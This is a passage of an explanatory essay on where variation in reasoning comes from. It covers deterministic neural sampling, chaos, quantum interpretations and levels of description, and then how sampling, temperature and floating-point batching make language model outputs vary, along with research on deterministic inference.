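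The same approach worked with spiking neurons and with a network that generated handwritten digits. However, in the simulations of simple on-off units, each sampling unit still updated its state at random times, so these simulations were not fully deterministic. It is also unclear whether any part of the brain serves mainly as a noise source. Jordan and colleagues suggest that one network's ordinary activity could serve as noise for another.

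Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2019), in *Stochasticity from function*, built such a system. They simulated 100 networks of six neurons, each network with its own target distribution, and gave every neuron background input from neurons in other networks instead of random spikes. This input was effectively noise because it was unrelated to the receiving network's task. During learning, the connection between two neurons was strengthened if they were active together less often than the target required, and weakened if they were active together too often.

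Dold and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The median divergence was 0.00106 for the connected networks and 0.00105 for separate networks with random input. Both are about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time. The connected networks had no source of randomness once their starting connections were set, yet they sampled almost exactly as well as networks with ideal noise.

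They repeated the test on a chip with physical circuits that imitate neurons, using 15 networks of four neurons. The divergence was 0.040, roughly that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 64% of the time. When a computer supplied random spikes, it was 0.025, which corresponds to a coin that lands heads about 61% of the time. The chip's parts are unreliable and it loses some spikes, so the result shows that the method tolerates imperfect components, but not that the chip was deterministic. In another simulation, one of four larger networks classified images of letters while the other three generated images of their own. The classifying network was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% for an idealised model.

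It is not yet known whether the cortex is wired to allow this. The method needs background connections whose correlations cancel out, or learning that compensates for those correlations, and Dold and colleagues say that further work must check these conditions against real connections. They also argue that unreliable synapses largely average out, or are poorly suited to guiding a search. But in Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex, synaptic noise alone quickly made activity diverge between runs, which suggests that unreliable synapses matter more than Dold and colleagues argue.

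### Sampling with chaos

Terada and Toyoizumi (2024), in *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, trained a single network to generate its own variation. The network had to judge which of five directions an object was in, using signals from two sets of unreliable sensory neurons that might represent sight and hearing. In one example, the evidence gave the third direction a probability of 68%, the fourth 29%, and the other three about 2% between them. The network pointed to one direction at each of 200 time steps. If it sampled perfectly from these probabilities, it would point to the third direction on about 137 steps and the fourth on about 59.

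During training, the researchers slightly disturbed the neurons at random and adjusted the connections according to whether the error rose or fell. They then switched the disturbances off, which made the network deterministic. Its choices closely matched the correct probabilities for many inputs, and the match improved when the network ran for longer. With no input, it pointed to each direction about as often as that direction had occurred in training, although it had never been trained without input.

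The network was not chaotic at first but became so as its performance improved. When Terada and Toyoizumi slightly changed its starting activity, the sequence of directions soon became completely different, but the proportions stayed almost the same. Chaos made the choice at each moment unpredictable but left the overall estimate reliable. If a person's answer depended on where such a network was pointing when they had to respond, the answer would vary like a random draw.

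The model is much simpler than a brain. It has five directions, and its neurons exchange firing rates instead of spikes. Its training also needs an error signal that compares the network's choices with the correct probabilities, and Terada and Toyoizumi don't explain how a brain would compute one. *Neural sampling in a balanced spiking network with internally generated variability* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does use spikes. Strong random connections between its neurons produce irregular firing, and weaker, organised connections shape that firing into samples. Both models show that such sampling is possible, but not that the brain does it.

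Terada and Toyoizumi suggest a way to test for chaos. A network that samples using noise could be tuned to behave much like a chaotic one, but a small disturbance should drastically change later activity only in the chaotic network. If a brain samples using chaos, disturbing a few neurons during a task should alter its activity without harming performance. Experiments have found that a single extra spike affects many other neurons, but Toyoizumi says in RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) that the effect is "still a debate". A positive result would not rule out noise, because a network can be both noisy and chaotic, as the simulated cortex was.

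The usefulness of variation is therefore no evidence that it is undetermined. If people judge the chance of rain from three remembered days, their judgements could have the same spread whether the choice of days depended on unreliable synapses, on spikes from unrelated networks or on chaos. The deterministic models show only that the brain could sample without chance, not that it is deterministic. Real synapses do fail, and psychologists can't tell whether the molecular events behind each failure are determined.

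## Whether physics settles what happens at root

Whether a synapse releases its transmitter on a given occasion depends on the thermal motion of the molecules around it. Physicists have well-supported theories of this motion. Werndl's test allows a theory's successes elsewhere to count as evidence, so by that test these theories are the best guide to whether the motion is determined.

### Molecules as billiard balls

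In classical mechanics, the physics that began with Newton, thermal agitation is determined. Every molecule has an exact position and velocity, and the forces on it fix how both will change. If a drop of water started again from the same complete state, every molecule would strike the same neighbours in the same order. The molecules would seem to move randomly only because nobody could track the motion of so many.

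Even this can be disputed. *Physics without Determinism* (2019) presents an alternative interpretation of classical physics in which a quantity need not have a determined value until something at a larger scale, such as a measuring apparatus, requires one. If the starting position in the baker's transformation were like this, each step would create another of its binary digits instead of revealing one that already existed.

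The bigger problem is that classical mechanics is only an approximation for molecules. In quantum mechanics a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact velocity, so the exact point where two molecules will collide is uncertain. Each collision magnifies the uncertainty, much as a slight error in aim grows when one billiard ball hits another. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) estimates how many collisions it takes before the uncertainty is as large as the objects themselves, so that it is unclear which of them will collide next. The answer is about eight for billiard balls, about 25 for bumper cars, and less than one for water at body temperature.

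By their estimate, a water molecule travels for only about a trillionth of a second between collisions. Classical mechanics therefore cannot predict which molecules will collide in the fluid around a synapse even a few trillionths of a second ahead. Whether anything else fixes those collisions depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

### What quantum mechanics implies about determinism

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a *wavefunction*, from which physicists calculate the probability of each result a measurement might give. Suppose an electron reaches a barrier that it has an even chance of passing through. Its wavefunction splits into two parts, one on each side. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how wavefunctions change, determines this split exactly, without randomness. But a detector always finds the electron on one side or the other. Physicists have several explanations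 for this, called interpretations, some of which are deterministic and others not.

The Copenhagen interpretation goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, who held that a particle's properties are not fixed until someone measures them. On that view, nothing determines beforehand which side the electron will be found on. Many physicists who favour Copenhagen today treat the wavefunction only as information about likely results, which leaves open whether anything deeper determines those results.

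Collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation so that a wavefunction occasionally shrinks to one of its parts, with or without an observer. In some versions, joining many particles together makes this far more likely, which explains why a detector never stays in two states at once. These theories are stochastic, so if an experimenter could replay the electron's approach from exactly the same state, the electron might pass through one time and bounce back the next.

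In Bohmian mechanics, the electron always has a definite position, and a "pilot wave" guides it. Its starting position determines whether it gets through, so a replay would always end the same way. That position is a hidden input, and the probability of one half reflects ignorance of it. No one can remove this ignorance in practice, because the theory matches the observed statistics only if the starting positions are spread out in a way that prevents anyone from predicting outcomes better than ordinary quantum mechanics does.

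Experiments based on a proposal by the physicist John Bell constrain hidden inputs of this kind. They show that particles cannot both have properties that exist independently of measurement and be influenced only by their immediate surroundings. In Bohmian mechanics, particles do have such properties, but distant particles can affect each other instantly.

The many-worlds interpretation drops the collapse. The electron both passes through and bounces back, and the detector and anyone reading it split into two branches, one for each result. The wavefunction of the whole universe always follows the Schrödinger equation, so the interpretation is deterministic, and a replay would produce the same branches. Since both results are certain to occur, it is hard to say what the probability of one half refers to. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* discusses a proposal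 by the physicist Lev Vaidman, in which an observer takes a sleeping pill before the measurement and wakes up before learning the result. Neither of the two later observers knows which branch they are in, and the probability can describe that ignorance, so a fully determined universe would still seem random to everyone inside it.

Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* describes a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, to which more than 1,100 researchers replied. The Copenhagen interpretation was the favourite of 36%, while 17% preferred views that quantum mechanics describes only our knowledge, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohmian mechanics and 4% collapse theories. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct, as opposed to adequate or useful. Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between* describes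 an older poll in which 64% agreed that randomness is a fundamental concept in nature and nobody preferred Bohmian mechanics.

Experiments have not settled the question so far, because the interpretations make broadly the same predictions. As with the particle among mirrors, the same observations fit both deterministic and indeterministic accounts. Werndl's test doesn't help here, because most of the successes of quantum mechanics count equally for Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, and for collapse theories, which are not. Future experiments may distinguish between the interpretations. Collapse theories alter the equation, so their predictions can differ slightly, and in 2025 physicists who measured the speed at which particles tunnel through barriers argued that their results did not fit Bohmian mechanics. In the *Nature* survey, 58% expected experiments to help decide between the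 interpretations.

### From a molecule to a tossed coin

Even if quantum events are undetermined, their effects might be too small to matter to a person. Albrecht and Phillips argue that these effects matter constantly, and that every probability people use successfully, including the even odds of a coin toss, originates in quantum uncertainty.

Albrecht and Phillips start their estimate for the coin with the nerves of the person tossing it. The signal that triggers the flip arrives with an uncertainty of about a millisecond. They cite work suggesting that fluctuations in the number of open ion channels can account for this uncertainty, and those fluctuations come from the surrounding fluid jostling proteins. They reason that if the motion of the fluid is quantum in origin, so is the timing of the flip.

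Suppose the hand is moving upwards at 5 metres per second and the flip adds another 5. If the flip comes a millisecond late, the hand rises another 5 millimetres first. The coin comes back down at about 10 metres per second, so it takes half a millisecond longer to reach the original height. The catch has a similar uncertainty, and the two combine to about 0.7 milliseconds (√2 × 0.5).

The effect on the result depends on how far the coin turns in that time. A coin of diameter *d* that leaves the thumb at speed *v* after a push on its edge spins 4*v*/(π*d*) times a second. For a coin one centimetre across, that is about 640 turns a second, or 0.45 of a turn in 0.7 milliseconds. Albrecht and Phillips round this to half a turn, which is enough to swap heads for tails.

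These numbers are generous, since a coin launched at 10 metres per second would rise about five metres. If it rose half a metre and measured two centimetres across, the same formulas would give only about 0.07 of a turn, which would change the result of roughly one toss in nine. The estimate leaves out variation in the strength of the flip, which would add to this. Albrecht and Phillips accept that they have neglected significant factors, and offer the calculation as a plausibility argument.

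Their wider claim is harder to assess. In Suppes's analysis, a fast enough toss has nearly the same odds even if the thrower's speeds vary for purely classical reasons, so quantum noise may be sufficient but not necessary for a fair coin.

Albrecht and Phillips say that a single useful probability with no quantum source would refute their claim. One candidate they consider is a bet on the millionth digit of pi, which no quantum event can alter. They reply that the digits contribute no randomness, because anyone who knew them could pick only places where the digit is 1. The bet is fair only if the choice of place has nothing to do with the digit, and a person's neurons or a roulette wheel makes that choice. This explains the bet well, but it makes their claim very difficult to refute, since any choice a person makes involves neurons.

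Only the lower part of the chain, from molecules to neurons, matters for the variation in people's answers. In the simulated cortex, one extra spike made two otherwise identical runs diverge, which suggests how the chain might continue. If quantum events are undetermined, two replays of the student's brain would probably soon differ in their exact pattern of spikes, but the student might still reach the same conclusion.

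*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) draws the more radical conclusion that the world is indeterministic at classical scales too. It describes a future that the present constrains probabilistically up to some horizon and leaves largely undetermined beyond it. This differs from the usual picture of forking paths, with a random event determining the path at each fork. Someone who accepts Bohmian mechanics or many worlds need not agree, because in both, molecules can be just as unpredictable even though the complete state determines everything.

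### Why this does not make the brain a quantum computer

A quantum event could nudge a synapse without the brain being a quantum computer. A quantum computer uses *superpositions*, in which a system is in several states at once, like the electron on both sides of the barrier. The superposition has to last until the computer has combined those states. The physicist Roger Penrose suggested that something like this happens in microtubules, tiny hollow cylinders that help cells keep their shape.

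Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such superpositions could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, each of these ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. Any particle that bounced off one of the ions would carry away information about the ion's position, which would destroy the superposition. This process is called *decoherence*. One collision with a water molecule is enough, because the molecule's wavelength at body temperature is about 0.03 nanometres, far smaller than the distance between the two positions.

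A single ion in the warm fluid of a cell would stay in superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds before a collision ended it. With a million ions, the first collision would come about a million times sooner, after 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A neuron takes between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a second to fire, and speech and thought take from a hundredth of a second to a second. Tegmark estimates that a superposition in a microtubule would last 10⁻¹³ seconds, while an electrical disturbance takes about five million times as long to travel along even a short one. These estimates are rough, but even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the superpositions would still end long before any of these processes finished.

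Decoherence removes the superposition but doesn't determine which alternative occurs. Tegmark gives the example of a person who counts silently to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. If the decision depends on a few calcium atoms at some synapses, as the physicist Henry Stapp had argued, quantum mechanics gives both outcomes a probability. Decoherence ensures that nobody ever feels a mixture of the two. According to Tegmark, the apparent randomness of the result is all that remains of quantum mechanics here, and a simulation of the brain can reproduce it with a random number generator.

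Stapp replied in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He argued that his theory, in which thoughts influence the brain, presupposes strong decoherence and does not use the effects that a quantum computer would need. At most, this shows that Tegmark's calculation doesn't refute the theory. It isn't evidence that thoughts act on the brain as Stapp proposes, and ordinary noise doesn't require them to.

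### One history at two levels

"Root" can also refer to the level of description, and in that sense much of the question can be answered without choosing an interpretation. The diagram below simplifies one that List uses. Each letter stands for a complete physical state of a student and their surroundings, and each row is one possible history.

```
PHYSICAL LEVEL

  time 1      time 2      time 3
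    p ────────► q ────────► r
    s ────────► t ────────► u
    v ────────► w ────────► x

STUDENT'S LEVEL

                 ┌──► leaning to A ──┬──► answers A
  undecided ─────┤                   └──► answers B
                 └──► leaning to B ─────► answers B

  undecided = p, s or v        answers A = r
  leaning to A = q or t        answers B = u or x
  leaning to B = w
```

At the physical level, every state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic. At the student's level, "undecided" covers three physical states with different futures, so even a complete description at that level leaves both answers possible. The same is true of "leaning to A". This involves no randomness, just as treating several positions of the baker's particle as the same cell involved none.

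List's claim depends on how the physical states are grouped. If descriptions at the student's level distinguished p, s and v, the branches would disappear. The diagram shows only that choices can be undetermined at the level of people in a determined physical world. Whether psychology has such branches depends on whether its best theories still allow more than one next step from a person's full state, as those theories define it.

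Butterfield's *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) explains that in Bohmian mechanics, a pilot-wave theory, the complete state, including the particles' positions, evolves deterministically. If we follow only the wavefunction, it appears to jump at random to the part that contains the particles. This apparent collapse is a branching at a coarser level of description, where the same wavefunction can be followed by different outcomes.

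Moving to a higher level can also remove randomness. List and Pivato's *Emergent Chance* describes a few drops of blue dye in a still tank of water. Water molecules knock each dye particle about unpredictably, but the dye's concentration follows the heat equation, which determines how it will spread. If each of a trillion particles has an even chance of ending up in the left half of the tank, the number there will typically differ from half by about one part in a million. Strictly speaking, the concentration is still stochastic, but no ordinary measurement would reveal the randomness.

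The dye could even be deterministic at the level of water molecules in the classical picture, random at the level of a single dye particle, and practically deterministic again at the level of concentration. Knowing whether a system is deterministic at one level therefore tells us little about the other levels. More generally, List and Pivato state in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) that coarser descriptions need not preserve either determinism or indeterminism.

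Averaging and careful design can together keep quantum fluctuations in a computer's parts from affecting its calculations. Albrecht and Phillips imagine a computer built so well that these fluctuations never affect them. If it simulated a gas, every fluctuation in the simulated gas would follow from the computer's starting state, whatever its electrons were doing.

### Is chance at a higher level only ignorance?

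List and Pivato claim that the branches in such a diagram can have objective chances. The obvious objection is that these chances merely reflect missing information. Someone who knew that the student was in state p would be certain of answer A, so a probability of one third for A seems to describe only the ignorance of someone who knows only that the student is undecided.

List and Pivato reply with a test, which is whether someone who knew the whole history would still be unable to tell the outcome. They compare a recorded football match with one that will take place tomorrow. A viewer who has watched half of the recording may give a team two chances in three of winning, but that probability reflects only ignorance, because anyone who knew the history of football would know the result. Knowing that history would not reveal the result of tomorrow's match, so a probability for it passes the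 test. A probability for the student's answer also passes before the student answers, because complete knowledge of the student's history, described at the level of beliefs and leanings, leaves both answers open. Once the answer is on paper, a teacher who hasn't looked at it is merely ignorant of it.

An objector will say the test is rigged because it excludes the physical details. List and Pivato answer that a probability always belongs to a level of description, so combining a higher-level chance with a lower-level state confuses two descriptions. They add that even if people use the higher level only because they can't track the molecules, tomorrow's match would still differ from the recording.

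Eagle (2019) says in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* that this dispute has reached a stalemate. Both sides agree that an outcome with some chance of happening must be possible, but the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer means possible given the full physical facts, and List and Pivato mean possible given the facts at a certain level. Eagle offers another argument against List and Pivato. While someone is still walking through a labyrinth, it seems unsettled whether they will reach the centre by noon, and only unsettled matters can be chancy. If physics had already determined the walker's route, the matter would be settled and so could not be chancy. Eagle thinks there are principled ways to resist this argument, but that they may have greater drawbacks than the replies to earlier arguments.

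When it comes to explaining why people's answers vary, much of the disagreement is about which facts to call "chance". Both sides accept that the student's complete physical state might allow only one answer while the student's beliefs and leanings allow two. Chance at the psychological level is enough to make the answer random if "random" means that nothing in the student's psychology settled it, but not if it means that the student could have given either answer from exactly the same physical state.

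### Which claims have to wait for physics

Physicists have not settled whether a person's complete physical state, together with whatever reaches them from outside, fixes everything they will go on to think. It does if Bohmian mechanics is right, and almost certainly does not if a collapse theory is. Under many worlds, the physical state determines all the branches, and if a quantum event affects which answer the person gives, they give different answers in different branches. Recording more of people's answers or neurons could not show which theory is right, because all three are compatible with the same variation.

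Whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the question alone doesn't determine a person's answer, and voltages and firing rates don't determine the next spike in a real brain, because synapses are unreliable.

Whether a person's beliefs, memories and leanings determine their next conclusion is a question for psychology. Proving Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, would not answer it, because a description of those mental states leaves out the positions of particles. Psychologists would still have to find out how much of the variation in people's conclusions disappears as they describe these mental states more fully.

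## Where randomness enters a language model

A language model is a program and a large set of stored numbers. Anyone who has both, along with the inputs, can run it again from the same state, which nobody can do with a person. Engineers can therefore find out why its answers vary. Part of the variation comes from the pseudo-random numbers the program normally uses to choose each piece of text. Most of the rest comes from rounding, because the way a server rounds its sums depends on what else it is processing.

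### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, which multiply and add them using stored numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while people use the model. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, based on how well it would continue the text. This run through the layers, called a *forward pass*, needs no random numbers, so with exact arithmetic the same text would always produce the same scores.

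The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model has read that no artist keeps bees and that every beekeeper is a chemist, and its answer so far is "Some chemists are not". To keep the example small, imagine that its vocabulary has only three words, "artists", "beekeepers" and "chemists", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If *sᵢ* is the score of word *i* and *T* is the temperature, then

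*pᵢ* = e^(*sᵢ*/*T*) / (e^(*s₁*/*T*) + e^(*s₂*/*T*) + e^(*s₃*/*T*)).

The program then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose range contains it.

| Word | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Range of draws | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | Range of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artists | 2 | 0.67 | 0 to 0.665 | 0.87 | 0 to 0.867 |
| beekeepers | 1 | 0.24 | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.12 | 0.867 to 0.984 |
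| chemists | 0 | 0.09 | 0.910 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.984 to 1 |

At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.70 gives "beekeepers", a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. At a temperature of 0.5, the same draw gives "artists", which is the valid conclusion. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, which makes the highest-scoring word more likely. That helps here only because "artists" has the highest score. If "beekeepers" did, a lower temperature would make the mistake more frequent.

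The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the seed determines it. Each time an engineer reruns the example with the same seed, the draw will be 0.70, and the model will choose "beekeepers" at a temperature of 1 and "artists" at 0.5. With unrelated seeds, two runs would produce different words about 49% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 23% of the time at 0.5.

Those figures are for a single word, but a full answer may need a thousand tokens, each drawn separately. If two runs with different seeds had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they would produce the same thousand-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

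When a server handles many requests at once and they all share one sequence of pseudo-random numbers, the draw each request gets depends on its place in the queue, even if the seed is fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a solution for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Each request has its own seed, from which the program computes a separate fluctuation for every token. It adds these to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The fluctuations follow a distribution that makes the program choose each token with exactly its softmax probability. With two tokens, this is the same as the threshold unit described earlier, except that an engineer can look up the fluctuation.

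Outside developers have less control over these settings than they used to, and with some models they cannot switch off the random draws. OpenAI offered a seed setting that it said would make outputs "mostly deterministic", but a developer reported in the company's forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that it was marked as deprecated and missing from a newer interface. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reports that those models reject the temperature setting. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out.

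### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the program picks the token with the highest score, without a random draw. Anthropic warns that even then identical inputs may produce different outputs.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, add numbers on many cores at once. Some GPU operations give results that depend on which core finishes first, but a forward pass normally doesn't use them. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that this timing, though a common explanation for randomness in a model's output, isn't the main cause. In his test, a GPU that multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time.

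The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 3, whose exact sum is 1241:

```
One at a time:   1230 + 4 → 1230     1230 + 4 → 1230     1230 + 3 → 1230
In two halves:   1230 + 4 → 1230        4 + 3 → 7        1230 + 7 → 1240
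```

In the first case, each small number is lost when the computer adds it to the large one. In the second, the computer adds two small numbers first, and their sum is big enough to affect the total. Real models keep more digits than this, but they perform an enormous number of additions. He adds eight numbers that should total zero and gets 102 different results, depending on the order.

The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a *batch*. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the GPU has cores to spare, so it splits the sum in two and adds the halves at the end. When there are four requests, each core can take a whole sum and add the numbers one at a time. The text of the other requests never enters the sum. The order depends only on the shape of the batch, meaning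 how many requests it contains and how long they are.

To see how much answers vary at a temperature of zero, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most frequent appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 distinct answers, so the 992 that agreed on Queens must have diverged later into at least 72 versions.

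He then replaced the routines that add numbers with *batch-invariant* ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical.

Thinking Machines Lab stresses that the server was deterministic and would have returned the same answers if it had received exactly the same set of requests again. Users see nondeterminism because they know only their own requests. The two descriptions don't conflict, because the operator counts everybody's requests as inputs, while other people's requests are a hidden input to each user, as the lever behind the screen was to an observer of Turing's lamp.

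The load on the server depends on when thousands of people decide to send a request, so whether that load is determined is as unsettled as whether people's choices are.

### Why most rounding errors vanish and a few change the text

Rounding differences occur in nearly every forward pass on a busy server, but they rarely change the next token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, one at a time. They then repeated the requests on a busy server and compared the two 512-token answers to each one. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched to the end. But after the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost immediately, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

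This comparison counts two sentences as different if their wording differs, even when they mean the same thing. The first difference in the Feynman answers was between Queens and New York City, and both versions are true because Queens is part of the city.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured differences in token probabilities between runs before those differences changed the text. They ran the same questions 50 times alongside one to 15 other questions, using four models and four kinds of GPU, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. They stopped comparing runs once any run chose a different token, so the preceding text was the same in every comparison.

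About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and about 1% moved by as much as 5 points. These figures understate the effect because most of the ten likeliest tokens have almost no chance of appearing. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved.

The scores themselves varied by similar amounts at every level of probability, so the difference comes from softmax. Suppose rounding widens the gap between two competing tokens' scores by 0.1. If the scores were equal, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%. If it was already ahead by 5, its probability rises only from 99.33% to 99.39%. This is why the effect hardly depended on the model or the GPU. It was also about the same for four versions of one model, from 270 million to 12 billion weights, though it grew with batch size.

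Rounding can also change the text when the temperature is above zero, even with a fixed seed, because the seed fixes the random draws but not the range of draws assigned to each word. In the three-word example, a draw of 0.66 gives "artists" at a temperature of 1, because that word's range ends at 0.665. If rounding lowered the word's score from 2 to 1.95, its range would end at 0.654, and the same draw would give "beekeepers".

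Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked for the source of these differences inside the model. They shifted the numbers that represent a prompt by a series of tiny amounts and recorded the model's final internal state before it computes the scores. They did this with 200 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 20 prompts on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

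Most of the steps from one shift to the next had no effect, and a few caused sudden jumps. The three-digit computer behaves the same way. Adding 4 to 1230 changes nothing, while adding 6 produces 1240, a change of 10. A small disturbance therefore either disappears or grows, and later layers can enlarge it further. Islam and colleagues found that the early layers usually determine which happens.

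They describe three regimes, according to the size of the disturbance:

- In the constant regime, the disturbance is too small to survive rounding, and the output stays the same to the last digit.
- In the chaotic regime, the disturbance survives but rounding errors dominate its effect. Shifts in quite different directions then grow by similar amounts, whatever the model's sensitivity to each direction would be in exact arithmetic.
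- In the signal-dominated regime, the change in the input is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the model responds to the change itself.

Storing numbers with more digits moves the boundaries between the regimes but does not remove them.

The amplification can exceed a factor of a million, but a disturbance of 10⁻¹⁰ amplified a millionfold is only 10⁻⁴. Whether this matters depends on how close the scores of the two leading tokens are. In the tests, the highest score led the next by 0.5 to 1 on average. In three of the four combinations of model and test set, this average lead stayed the same to four decimal places as the shifts grew.

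Tiny numerical shifts can change which token a model picks when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the numbers representing it until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then tested a fine grid of tiny shifts around that point. The winning token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time, and a map of the winners showed hundreds of separate patches. This shows how erratic the choice becomes at a tie, but not how often ties occur, since the researchers had to create this one. They also suspect that numerical instability explains many failures of AI systems that work in teams, but they tested only single models.

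*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a tie that arose without such adjustment. The model Qwen3-8B answered the same question repeatedly at a temperature of zero. At the 280th token, a score came out as 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, which swapped the order of the two leading tokens, and the answers diverged from there. In the 16-bit number format commonly used for such models, scores of this size come only in steps of 0.125, so this one had moved by the smallest possible amount. If two tokens whose scores differ by 0.125 were the only candidates, the model would pick them 53% and 47% of the time at a temperature of 1.

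A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a disturbance can grow for only that many steps, although Islam and colleagues call the pass chaotic. The loop that feeds each chosen token back into the model is closer to chaos in the strict sense, because a change in the last digit of one score can change which token is chosen, and that token influences every later forward pass.

### How repeatable a server can be

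The run in which the two tokens swapped places is also an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's account, because the model was answering only one request at a time. Qi and colleagues traced the difference to a default routine for *attention*, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. On one type of GPU, the Nvidia H100, this routine gave slightly different results for identical inputs, and four identical runs produced two or three different texts, depending on the set-up. When they switched the routine off, the runs matched exactly. They did not establish why it varies. This forward pass varied even though the batch was the same, but most may well repeat exactly in that case.

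With ordinary batching, changing the other requests in the batch often changed the wording, and only about 53% of pairs of runs produced the same text. Practical consequences were much rarer. In a test that required models to call software tools, two of 188 requests led to a different call.

Batch-invariant routines remove this source of variation but are slower. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of about 34% with its faster versions of these routines. One request that requires a repeatable answer can also slow responses for users who don't need one, because the slower routines then apply to the whole batch. In Gond and colleagues' test, a server working on 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second when none required a repeatable answer and 415 when one did.

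Several methods from 2026 avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the ordinary routines and controlling the shape of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Gond and colleagues generate text quickly, recompute short stretches of it in a fixed way, and go back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back. Qi and colleagues fix the layout only for the requests that need it, which in their tests took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching.

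Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, formally define the goal of all these methods. A server is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same sampler state, such as the seed, get identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach. This must hold whatever else the server is doing, as long as the model, hardware and software stay the same. The definition covers any temperature, because choosing a token from the scores is deterministic once the sampler state is part of the input. In an example from vLLM, another widely used program for running models, batch-invariant mode with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42 returns the same text whatever the size or order of the batch.

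The definition is hard to meet because batching isn't the only thing that varies on a server. The server may split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored work when two prompts begin alike, and either can change the order of addition. Qin and colleagues tested the special modes of vLLM and SGLang against all of these variations. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly every configuration passed every test. For Gemma3-4B, another small model, every configuration failed some comparisons in every kind of test. The tests compared every digit of the scores, though, so many of these failures would probably not have changed a token.

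Qin and colleagues' system always performs the same additions in the same order for a given position in the text. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The researchers also used software to check a proof that the results must match. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler is correct.

Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover different hardware or new versions of the software. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that answers can also change with the number of GPUs that share a model, and that making the routines batch-invariant doesn't solve this. OpenAI's seed setting came with a "system fingerprint", a label that changes when the company updates the configuration of its servers. A developer who got a new answer to an old question could use the label to check whether the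 question had gone to the same system.

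## Comparing variation in people and in language models

"Variation in people" can mean that one person answers differently on different occasions, or that different people answer differently on the same occasion. Researchers who compare people with a language model have to choose one of these meanings, and the choice can reverse the result.

### One person or a crowd

Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether their town should build a bridge. Sixty would always say yes and 40 would always say no, however often they were asked. Each person is consistent, but two people picked at random disagree about 48% of the time. If a language model says yes in 80% of its runs, two runs disagree 32% of the time, so its answers vary more than any one person's but less than answers across the town.

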